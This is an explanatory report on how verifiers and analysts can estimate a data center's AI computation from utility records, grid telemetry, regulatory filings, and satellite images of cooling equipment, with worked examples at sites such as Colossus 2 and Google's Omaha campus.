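# Estimating a Data Center's Computation from Electricity, Heat and Grid Data

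## How computation shows up as electricity and heat

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers. The computers use electricity to do arithmetic, nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and cooling equipment moves the heat outdoors. An analyst can therefore use electricity records and thermal images of a site to estimate indirectly how much computation it performs, when, and of what kind. These estimates are rough, and their accuracy depends on what the analyst wants to know and how close to the computers the measurements are taken.

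Interest in these estimates comes largely from proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same. Proposed limits are often stated as an amount of arithmetic, so a verifier (the party that checks compliance) needs an estimate of the arithmetic performed that does not depend on the operator's word.

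### From the chip to the open air

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. Each multiplication or addition is an operation, usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation, though people often use the abbreviation loosely for whole-number arithmetic too. A United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

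Each operation inside a chip switches many transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny electrical load. All of that energy becomes heat in the silicon. An operation uses very little energy, but a chip can perform trillions of them per second. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. At one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, that rate takes 312 watts. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from such a chip, in which the lowest energy per operation in that format was slightly above one picojoule.

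Operators pack GPUs tightly so the chips can exchange data quickly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a rack (a cabinet a little over two meters tall) that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in data centers without AI commonly draw about a tenth of that. Air removes heat too slowly at such densities, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outside, refrigeration machines called chillers release the heat to the air, either by blowing air over their coils or through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates.

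Besides the computing equipment, cooling uses electricity, lighting and security systems use a small amount, and the transformers and backup-power units between the grid connection and the racks each lose a little in conversion. A meter where the supply enters the site records the total. When the site is running steadily, the heat leaving it very nearly equals the electricity entering it, so heat provides a second measurement of the same total. This measurement lags behind the electricity meter because the water and the building take time to warm up and cool down. It gives no further information about what the chips were doing, because a joule warms the water by the same amount whether it came from a useful calculation or an idle chip.

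### Facility power, IT power and PUE

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and energy is power added up over time, measured in kilowatt-hours. A site that draws 10 megawatts for a day uses 240 megawatt-hours. The difference matters because many records hold only energy, and a site that runs at half load all month uses the same total as one that runs at full load for half the month and then switches off. A load record, which is a series of power or energy readings at fixed intervals, can distinguish these cases if the intervals are short enough.

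Facility power is what the whole site draws. IT power is the part that goes to the servers and network equipment. The link between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = PUE × IT power

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), the international standard for PUE, defines it as the site's total energy over twelve continuous months divided by the energy of its IT equipment over the same months. The ratio therefore describes yearly energy, and applying it to power at a given moment assumes that it is steady. In practice it varies somewhat, because cooling usually takes more electricity on a hot afternoon than on a winter night. The standard calls a ratio over any other period interim PUE. It also allows IT energy to be measured at any of three places: the output of the backup-power units, the output of the distribution equipment,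 or the IT equipment itself. Measuring at either of the first two counts some electrical losses as IT energy, so two identical sites can report different values.

Plausible PUE values fall in a fairly narrow range. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 from an annual industry survey, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, with new facilities routinely at 1.3 or lower. If a meter shows 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.52 implies 66 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 implies 77. Knowing the cooling design can reduce this gap of about 17%. Converting IT power to operations introduces much larger errors, and PUE doesn't help there because, as ISO/IEC state, it doesn't account for how heavily a site uses its IT equipment.

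### Capacity and activity

Capacity is the most power a site could use, or the most computation it could perform, with its installed equipment. Activity is how much it uses or performs at a given time. The two are easy to confuse because most published figures measure capacity. For example, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied each chip's rated maximum power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The estimate therefore assumes that every chip runs at maximum power at the same time.

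An estimate that assumes GPUs always draw their rated power can be far too high. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. The GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated maximum. A company training a large model would probably keep its chips busier, since a university cluster runs many short and experimental jobs.

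The two main kinds of AI activity are training and inference. Training produces a model. The chips process a batch of data, adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce its errors, and repeat. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through each repetition together, calculating and then exchanging results, so their power rises and falls about once a second. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. Because requests arrive irregularly and serving software regroups them at every step, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates inference as power that fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

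Utilization is the share of the chips' peak operation rate that is in use. Monitoring software reports a different measure called "GPU utilization", which is only the share of time in which the chip is doing anything. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran training jobs on six types of GPU. On one of them, AMD's MI210, the software reported 100% in every test, including tests in which the chip ran at about 1% of its peak operation rate.

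### Why power is a poor count of operations

Baker and colleagues (2025) held that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, because utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Measurements since then favor their view over that of an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). In it, Wasil, Reed and colleagues wrote that a fairly accurate energy measurement should convert into a reasonable approximation of a facility's operations, though coarse measurements might reveal only large violations.

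The physics fits in one line. For a single chip,

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

A power reading does not directly give the operation rate, because the energy per operation and the overhead both vary, and the operator partly controls both.

Overhead is the power that hardware draws even when it is doing no arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues found that one idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, with the highest draw just after a heavy job. In a job that Lei and colleagues traced on an L40S, another Nvidia GPU, the chip drew about 110 watts while the program was loaded but inactive and about 35 watts after it ended. When they left chips in the loaded but inactive state for over half an hour, the power stayed high. Jobs that served live requests were in this state for 61% of their running time and used 48% of their energy there, compared with 13% and 6% for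 training jobs. A data center full of models that are loaded but inactive can therefore draw substantial power while doing relatively little computation.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. Numbers with more bits use more circuitry. Kimpson and colleagues timed and metered matrix multiplications, which make up most AI arithmetic, in five formats on the A100. The format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a further factor of 1.88, because transistors use energy when bits flip, and few bits flip in a stream of zeros. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible.

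Those are extremes for bare multiplications, and the differences are less clear-cut in working software. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured inference on newer Nvidia chips and found that models in an 8-bit format used more energy than their 16-bit versions, by a median of 30%, when the chip handled only 8 to 16 requests at a time. Converting numbers between formats used more energy than the 8-bit format saved. At 65 requests or more, the 8-bit versions nearly always used less. Learning the format therefore removes much of an analyst's uncertainty, but not all of it.

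Memory traffic also complicates estimates of computation from power. Fetching a number from a chip's main memory uses far more energy than multiplying it, and the chip keeps drawing power while its arithmetic units wait for data. The effect is strongest when the chip handles few items at once, because it must then move all the model's parameters for very little arithmetic. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, utilization was 28–44% when training on 128 texts at a time and below 1.3% when training on one. The operation rate was therefore lower by a factor of twenty or more with one text, but power was still around 60% of its level with 128. Inference follows the same pattern. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token (a word or piece of a word) by a factor of three to five.

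Power is still a good guide to computation for someone who already knows what is running. When Enskat and Wiesner held the chip type, number format and batch size fixed, a linear model predicted power from utilization with an average error of about 1%. With only the chip type fixed, the error was around 10%. But a verifier usually does not know what is running, and an operator with something to hide can choose number formats and batch sizes that help conceal it. Estimating how much undeclared work could go undetected in an energy reading in the worst case requires a separate calculation.

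### Four questions and four levels of access

What a verifier might ask of electricity or heat data comes down to four questions, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Is the site running?
2. How much power does it draw?
3. How many operations does it perform?
4. Is it training a model?

Even to tell whether a data center is running, an analyst must first identify the right building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (the H100 is an Nvidia GPU commonly used as a yardstick for AI chips). It cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that size, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can draw as much power. Signs of activity can show that a data center is running, but estimating its power draw requires a calibrated measurement. To estimate the number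 of operations from that power, the analyst also needs to know the number formats, batch sizes and idle time. The count also depends on what is included, because training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. The chips use energy on these repeated steps, but a count based on the model's design leaves them out.

Recognizing training requires finding the once-a-second rhythm, but it doesn't require counting operations. Hourly averages erase that rhythm. This task comes last because the rhythm can drift, an operator can disturb it, and other machinery with a similar cycle can produce a similar one.

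The answers depend on access, which comes in four levels:

- Remote observation uses satellite images, thermal images and public filings. It needs no help from the operator or the host state. Rows of chillers are large and must stand in the open, so they are hard to hide.
- Existing utility and grid records are measurements that somebody already makes for billing or for running the grid. The holder normally has to agree to share them, although Wasil and colleagues note that a state could also obtain grid data by espionage.
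- A meter that the verifier installs at the facility requires the operator's consent, and in return the verifier chooses the instrument and how often it takes readings. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole site, according to Baker and colleagues, but inspectors may also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.
- A sensor at the chip measures the GPU's own supply, so the verifier no longer has to estimate and subtract the cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that precise readings could mean altering the servers to fit one device per chip, thousands in all.

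Sampling rates also differ greatly between levels. Kimpson and colleagues compare a probe on a GPU's power cables, which takes ten million readings a second, with a meter at a rack or facility input, for which they consider roughly ten a second realistic. But measuring close to the chip is not enough to determine the number of operations. The 25-fold spread in energy per operation on the A100 comes from measurements of a single GPU, which excluded the cooling plant and neighboring equipment.

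## Which electricity records exist and who can obtain them

The readings that utilities and grid operators already take are the best existing evidence of a data center's activity, but nearly all of them are confidential. Permits, regulatory filings and announcements of power purchases are easier to get, but they mostly describe what a company plans or is allowed to do. An analyst without the utility's help therefore tends to know much more about a site's capacity than about its activity.

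### Bills and interval meters

A large customer's monthly bill typically lists the energy used and the peak demand, which is the highest average power over any 15 or 30 minutes of the month. If a bill for a 30-day month lists 43,200 megawatt-hours and a peak of 100 megawatts, the site's average power was 60 megawatts. The bill doesn't show how power varied during the month. The site may have drawn about 60 megawatts all month apart from one busy half hour, or it may have drawn 100 megawatts for half the month and 20 for the other half.

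The readings behind the bill can tell them apart. Interval meters on large sites usually store the energy used in each 15-minute period, though some use five minutes or an hour. The utility often has the readings by the next day and may correct them before it issues the bill. These meters measure facility power, and only the part that crosses the connection to the grid, so a generator or battery on the customer's side changes the reading without leaving a separate trace. Utilities and grid operators can track a facility's total load, as ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* explains, but they can't see how it divides between computing and cooling. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group.)

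The utility holds the meter readings, and the customer can normally get a copy. State law, commission rules and the service contract generally prevent US utilities from releasing a customer's data without the customer's consent or a legal order. When a landlord rents space to several companies, the landlord is usually the utility's customer, and the utility's meter records only the tenants' combined use. Figures for each tenant then exist only if the landlord has installed its own meters, as many do to pass on the cost of power.

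### Substation and grid-operator telemetry

Grid control rooms receive a constant stream of measurements, called telemetry, from substations. Ordinary instruments report the power flowing through each line and transformer every few seconds. Phasor measurement units measure voltage and current against a shared satellite clock and commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. Fault recorders take thousands of samples a second, but usually only for a short time around a disturbance. Operators see telemetry almost at once, while an outsider would have to ask for the archive.

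Recognizing training depends on how often power is measured. A rhythm of about one cycle per second shows up properly only with more than two readings a second, so phasor units could in principle capture it, but ordinary substation readings are too infrequent.

The usefulness of a power measurement also depends on where it is taken. A very large data center often has its own substation, and the power flowing through it almost equals the site's load. A smaller one may share equipment with a factory or a town. According to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a policy paper for ARI, most large loads have no real-time monitoring of their own. When demand suddenly drops, investigators have to rely on recordings made near the data centers. Drops of about 1,500 megawatts have occurred on both the eastern United States and Texas grids when data centers switched to backup generation. In one such event,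 60 data centers in Virginia disconnected after voltage fluctuations triggered their protective equipment. An analyst with only the grid's telemetry might conclude that the computers had stopped, although the sites were running on their own generators.

Transmission companies and grid operators hold these data and share them with each other under confidentiality agreements. Federal rules on critical energy infrastructure information also restrict access to engineering details that could help an attacker. A verifier would need the grid company's agreement, and perhaps the government's, even if the data center's operator had consented.

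### Regional demand statistics

Public statistics cover whole regions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs ten electric power surveys. According to EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension*, one is daily and the rest are monthly or annual, and they collect data from the organizations that produce, deliver and sell electricity. Consumers don't fill them in. The daily survey provides hourly demand for each balancing authority, the body that matches supply to demand within an area, and EIA publishes it within about a day. An annual survey, Form 861, gives each utility's sales by state and broad class of customer. Its results come out most of a year later and don't separate data centers from other businesses.

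Such figures can show an industry's growth. Data centers rose from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use to about 23% in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026), and they account for 96% of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020. Their share can be higher in a single city. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers at 42% of electricity demand in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin.

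Regional electricity figures show very little about one site. A 100-megawatt data center is about 0.1 percent of demand in a region that averages 90,000 megawatts, and a slightly warmer afternoon changes the total by far more. The exception is a small utility with one dominant customer, where subtracting an estimate of everyone else's use can reasonably estimate that customer's load. Statistical agencies sometimes withhold figures for such areas for this reason.

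### Interconnection requests, commission filings and air permits

Before a data center can connect to the grid, its developer files an interconnection request with the utility. Maksimov notes that operators report peak demand at a single connection point, which lets the utility build enough equipment but doesn't describe how the load will behave. The request contains no time series and may come years before the site opens. Utilities often publish the total of the requests they have received but keep customers' names confidential.

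Many requests never become data centers, because developers may approach several utilities about one project, so a request is weak evidence even of capacity unless someone tracks its outcome. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes measures meant to weed out speculative projects, including special tariffs (regulated sets of prices and conditions) for large loads. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) covers a US Department of Energy filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission and wholesale power. In it, the department argued for the ability to track continuously whether a project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled.

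State utility commissions, which approve the prices that utilities charge, hold better evidence. Utilities file long-term demand forecasts with them, and sometimes contracts with large customers. A contract may include how much power the customer has reserved and how that amount will increase each year. These documents usually become public within weeks or months, with the customer's name and the key numbers blacked out. Parties to the case can often read the full version if they accept a protective order that forbids sharing the document.

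Payments under such a contract are poor evidence of how much electricity a data center uses. Some tariffs set a minimum charge so that other customers don't pay for equipment built for a data center that fails to grow. If the minimum is 80% of a 200-megawatt reservation, the customer pays for 160 megawatts whether the site draws 160 megawatts or 20.

Air permits cover equipment that burns fuel, chiefly backup diesel generators and gas turbines. They list the number and rated size of the machines and limit their emissions or hours of operation. An analyst can use the permits to check capacity estimates. State or local environmental agencies issue them, normally before construction, and some permits also require periodic reports of hours run. They are among the easiest US records to obtain, since the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies withhold emissions data as trade secrets. But a site can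 have generators or turbines without a permit. According to ARI, the AI company xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee, and this became known only after civil-society groups paid for flights over the site.

### Why a power-purchase agreement doesn't show consumption

A power-purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generation project. It sets the price and how much of the project's output the buyer gets. The buyer's own consumption is recorded on a different meter, often in a different place, so the hundreds of megawatts that technology companies often announce in these deals don't measure the size of their data centers. Tanner and colleagues report that large technology companies signed 43% of all clean-energy power-purchase agreements worldwide in 2024.

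For example, a data center might draw a steady 60 megawatts, or about 526 gigawatt-hours a year, and its owner might agree to buy everything a 200-megawatt solar farm produces. Solar farms reach their rated power only in strong sun. If this one averages 25% of its rated power, it produces 50 megawatts on average, or 438 gigawatt-hours a year. The announced 200 megawatts is more than three times the data center's draw, but the farm's average output is 10 megawatts below it. At night the farm produces nothing, and the data center still needs 60 megawatts from other power stations. If the owner then switches off half the servers and the load falls to 30 megawatts, neither the contract nor the farm's output changes.

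Many agreements don't involve delivery to the buyer. In a "virtual" agreement, the solar farm sells its electricity on its local market, and one company pays the other the difference between the market price and an agreed price. The farm and the data center can be on separate grids. One agreement may also cover electricity use at dozens of sites, or at sites the company hasn't built yet.

Contracts with nuclear plants come closer to matching a data center's steady demand, but they also don't show how much electricity it actually uses. Tanner and colleagues describe a 12-year contract that gives Data4, a data center operator, 40 megawatts of capacity from the reactors of the French utility EDF. Data4's servers could draw less than that, or more if other suppliers provide the rest. The buyer and seller normally keep the full terms of such agreements confidential. The public usually learns the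 project's capacity, the length of the contract and the names of the parties, often on the day of signing and years before any power flows.

### Reporting duties in the United States

According to EIA, no US source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. In March, the agency launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The following month, EIA's administrator wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilots would help the agency learn which questions would work in a mandatory survey, and that he expected to complete them by the end of September.

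On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a national annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses and plans to begin in 2027 with data for 2026. The official notice doesn't state whether companies must respond. It estimates that each response will take about 8.7 hours, which suggests that the survey would collect yearly totals and site descriptions more than detailed load records.

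Even a complete survey would be of little direct use to a verifier. EIA would publish only aggregates under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. That law allows individual answers to be used only for statistical purposes, so another agency couldn't use a company's answers to check that company's compliance with an AI agreement unless the company consented.

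President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. The act requires EIA to revise Form 861 to cover computational loads, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Its cost-sharing provisions apply to both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). If the new Form 861 figures combine AI with mining, they will be hard to use as a measure of AI computation.

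Grid regulators want more detailed information to help prevent blackouts. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's main grids, issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about computational loads. Maksimov recounts that NERC had issued a Level 2 alert in 2025 after a series of disturbances, and concluded from the responses that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The first action in the 2026 alert is for grid companies to collect detailed information on computational loads and make providing it a condition for connection. Other actions cover modeling, commissioning, operation and protection. Data center owners have no obligation to follow the alert, which is addressed to grid companies.

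Binding rules may come next. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has submitted reliability standards to FERC for data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts from lines above 100 kilovolts. FERC has also approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads in the region run by the grid operator PJM. When PJM proposed the registry in July, Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that large users in 13 states could have their power cut back during shortages. Such a registry would help an analyst identify the right sites and their approximate size, but it wouldn't provide a history of their use.

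State rules differ widely, and many concern payment for new grid equipment more than disclosure. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires a customer seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about similar requests that could lead the customer to change or withdraw this one. Companies don't always answer requests for information, though. When a Texas agency surveyed data center companies about their water use, fewer than a third replied (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*).

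In their voluntary corporate reports, most large operators publish one electricity total for the whole company, and Amazon's could include its grocery stores and warehouses. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the business.

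### Reporting duties in the European Union and China

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on each site once a year to a European database. Tanner and colleagues list total energy consumption, water use and renewable energy among the indicators. The public sees national and EU-wide totals, while authorities keep site-level figures confidential. A verifier with access to the site-level figures could calculate a site's average power for the year but couldn't tell when the site was busy.

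The EU's AI Act adds a requirement that applies to each model rather than to each data center. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, and Tanner and colleagues report that legal analysts take this to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers that follow an associated voluntary code are also expected to document the energy used in training. Comparing the declared training energy with the metered energy of the site that hosted the run would be a useful check, although the provider calculates the declared figure and may have used several sites.

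In China, the National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity use for broad sectors of the economy. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of the country's electricity and so hold most of its meter data. The Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use to the authorities annually. By heat content, that threshold equals a steady electrical load of about 9 megawatts, which a large AI data center would exceed. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international verifier might not count as such a body, but it would be unwise to plan on getting Chinese meter data without the government's consent.

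### What analysts assume without meter data

The most detailed public inventory of large US data centers shows the difference between capacity and activity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates the electricity use of hyperscale sites, the very large facilities that serve cloud and internet companies, between May 2024 and April 2025. The team had no metered consumption data for any of these sites.

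They began with 675 sites from Baxtel, a commercial data provider that compiles records from news reports, satellite images, contact with operators and other sources. They matched the addresses to building outlines and checked aerial images for the large uniform buildings and electrical equipment typical of such sites. This left 403 sites with a known floor area. Baxtel supplied the power capacity of 397, and they used a statistical model to estimate the other six from floor area, climate and grid region. When tested on sites with known capacity that were not used to fit it, the model was off by 8 megawatts on average, about a fifth of the typical site's 40 megawatts. Because only six capacities were estimated this way, the error hardly changes the national total, but it would matter a good deal to someone investigating one of those six sites.

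The main assumption comes in the next step:

annual energy = facility capacity × hours in the year × load factor

The load factor is average power divided by capacity. Guidi and colleagues couldn't observe it, so they calculated total electricity use with four different values, applying each to every site. A load factor of 0.48 gives 68 terawatt-hours, 0.58 gives 82, 0.663 gives 93 and 0.70 gives 99. They treat 0.58 as the central case, based partly on power-flow modeling. An earlier draft by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used only 0.663 and reported 93.66 terawatt-hours. The new central estimate is about 12% lower for the same 403 sites over the same twelve months.

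Comparing these estimates with other totals can't show which load factor is right. Guidi and colleagues derive a national hyperscale total of roughly 120 terawatt-hours from International Energy Agency figures, and their own estimates range from 56% to 82% of that total. A low load factor with good coverage of the nation's sites would fit this comparison as well as a high load factor with poor coverage. The agency's figure is also an estimate, as is the US government's main one. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates national use from equipment shipments and models of how much electricity each device consumes.

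A range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours is informative for national energy policy. The method is much less useful for checking a single site, because the load factor is what a verifier wants to find out. A 40-megawatt site gets an estimate of 168 to 245 gigawatt-hours a year whether its servers were busy or idle, and its true use could lie well outside that range, since the four values describe an average over hundreds of sites. The inventory also can't separate AI from other computing, a split that operators don't disclose for individual facilities.

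The table shows what an analyst can learn from each record about the four questions, assuming that the analyst has obtained the record and that no generator or battery is hiding part of the load.

| Record | Usual time resolution | Is the site running? | How much power does it draw? | How many operations? | Is it training a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One month, plus the peak | Yes, after the month ends | Monthly average and peak | Rough upper limit | No |
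| Interval meter | 5 to 60 minutes | Yes | Yes, facility power | Upper limit; an estimate needs details of the work | No, too slow for the rhythm |
| Ordinary substation telemetry | A few seconds | Yes, if the site has its own line | Yes, if the site has its own line | As for an interval meter | No, too slow for the rhythm |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or more readings a second | Yes, if close to the site | Yes, if close to the site | As for an interval meter | Possible in principle |
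| Regional demand statistics | One hour to one year | Only if the site dominates the area | Only if the site dominates the area | No | No |
| Site report to a government | One year | Yes, months later | Annual average | Rough upper limit | No |
| Interconnection request | None | No | Planned peak only | No | No |
| Utility-commission filing | None, or a yearly schedule | Sometimes | Reserved capacity, if not blacked out | No | No |
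| Air permit | None, or periodic hours run | No | Size of on-site generators only | No | No |
| Power-purchase agreement | None | No | No, contracted supply only | No | No |

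## Estimating power from outside: cooling equipment and thermal images

An analyst who can't get a site's electricity records can still photograph it. Daylight images show the cooling equipment, from which the analyst can usually estimate the site's capacity to within about 40%. Thermal images show which machinery is warm, so they can reveal whether part of a site is running. Nobody has publicly shown that thermal images can measure how much power a data center draws.

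### Counting chillers and cooling towers

A data center can't run more computers than its cooling equipment can keep cool, so the size of that equipment indicates how much power the computers could draw. Epoch AI uses this to maintain a public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on December 3, 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

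Analysts first find the site, usually from news reports, company announcements or permits, and confirm it on a satellite image. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, together with a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is more likely a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

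The analyst then identifies the type of cooling and counts the units. Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with a few large fans, often several meters across. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans on top. The analyst can recognize most of a site's main features when each pixel covers 50 centimeters, but generally needs pixels smaller than 30 centimeters to see the fans on a chiller.

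Next comes the cooling capacity of each unit. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between the heat a unit can remove and what a satellite can see: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Two formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

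facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so its total capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power. Peak PUE, the site's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power, tends to be a little higher than the yearly PUE. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

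### From cooling to chips and operations

Estimating computation also requires knowing, or guessing, which chips are inside:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

peak operations per second = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip

Chip power is the maximum listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers the other IT equipment in the building. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads combined bring IT power to 1.74 watts per watt of AI chip power. Peak operations are counted in 8-bit formats, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use. Dividing the site's peak operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the 8-bit peak of one H100, gives its size in H100-equivalents.

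An early image of Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025. Epoch AI judged that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.7 megawatts each. If that is all IT power and the chips are the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 servers, rated at up to 1,200 watts, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts. The site could then hold about 96,000 chips. Each peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the total is about 4.8 × 10²⁰, or 240,000 H100-equivalents. The owner later disclosed about 110,000 chips, or 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate from the image was about 13% too low.

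That calculation used the right chip, but Epoch AI often has to infer the type from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then, allowing three months between sale and installation. The chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists five existing and planned buildings in Nebraska, each with 79 megawatts of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, from 2026, has 111,000, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to have about 400,000 in 2028. The cooling equipment might look the same from above at all five, but the fifth would have about ten times the computing capacity of the first because Google's newer chips do more operations per joule.

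When a company discloses how many chips it has, Epoch AI calculates IT power from that number. Epoch considers this method more reliable than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose their chip counts.

### How far off the capacity estimates are

A unit's actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on its operating temperatures. Epoch AI has found smaller errors where it could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had already adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors, so this comparison isn't an independent test. Based on a further analysis, it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the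 true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts is a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

The closest match is at Omaha. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion (three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton), that equals 211.7 megawatts. The two figures agree within 1%, but both are capacities rather than measurements of the heat removed. They are also far above the 79 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI lists for each Omaha building. Spare towers could account for some of the gap. The check therefore supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but estimating IT power from that capacity depends on how much spare cooling the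 owner installed.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power at the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Agreement among several kinds of evidence is more convincing than a close match on one, although the highest estimate is 37% above the lowest.

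Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, but the equipment there turned out to be air-cooled condensers. These also have arrays of large round fans, but they remove much less heat per cubic meter of air because they don't evaporate water. At Omaha, each cooling-tower fan corresponds to about 15 megawatts, roughly nine times as much as an entire air-cooled chiller at Colossus 2. Epoch AI noticed the Fairwater mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, and it might have missed an error of 50%.

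Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard building design, which has no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers also usually stand indoors, although their cooling towers remain visible. Small sites are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a satellite-image classifier that Clymer built in 2025, which missed four data centers, all with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

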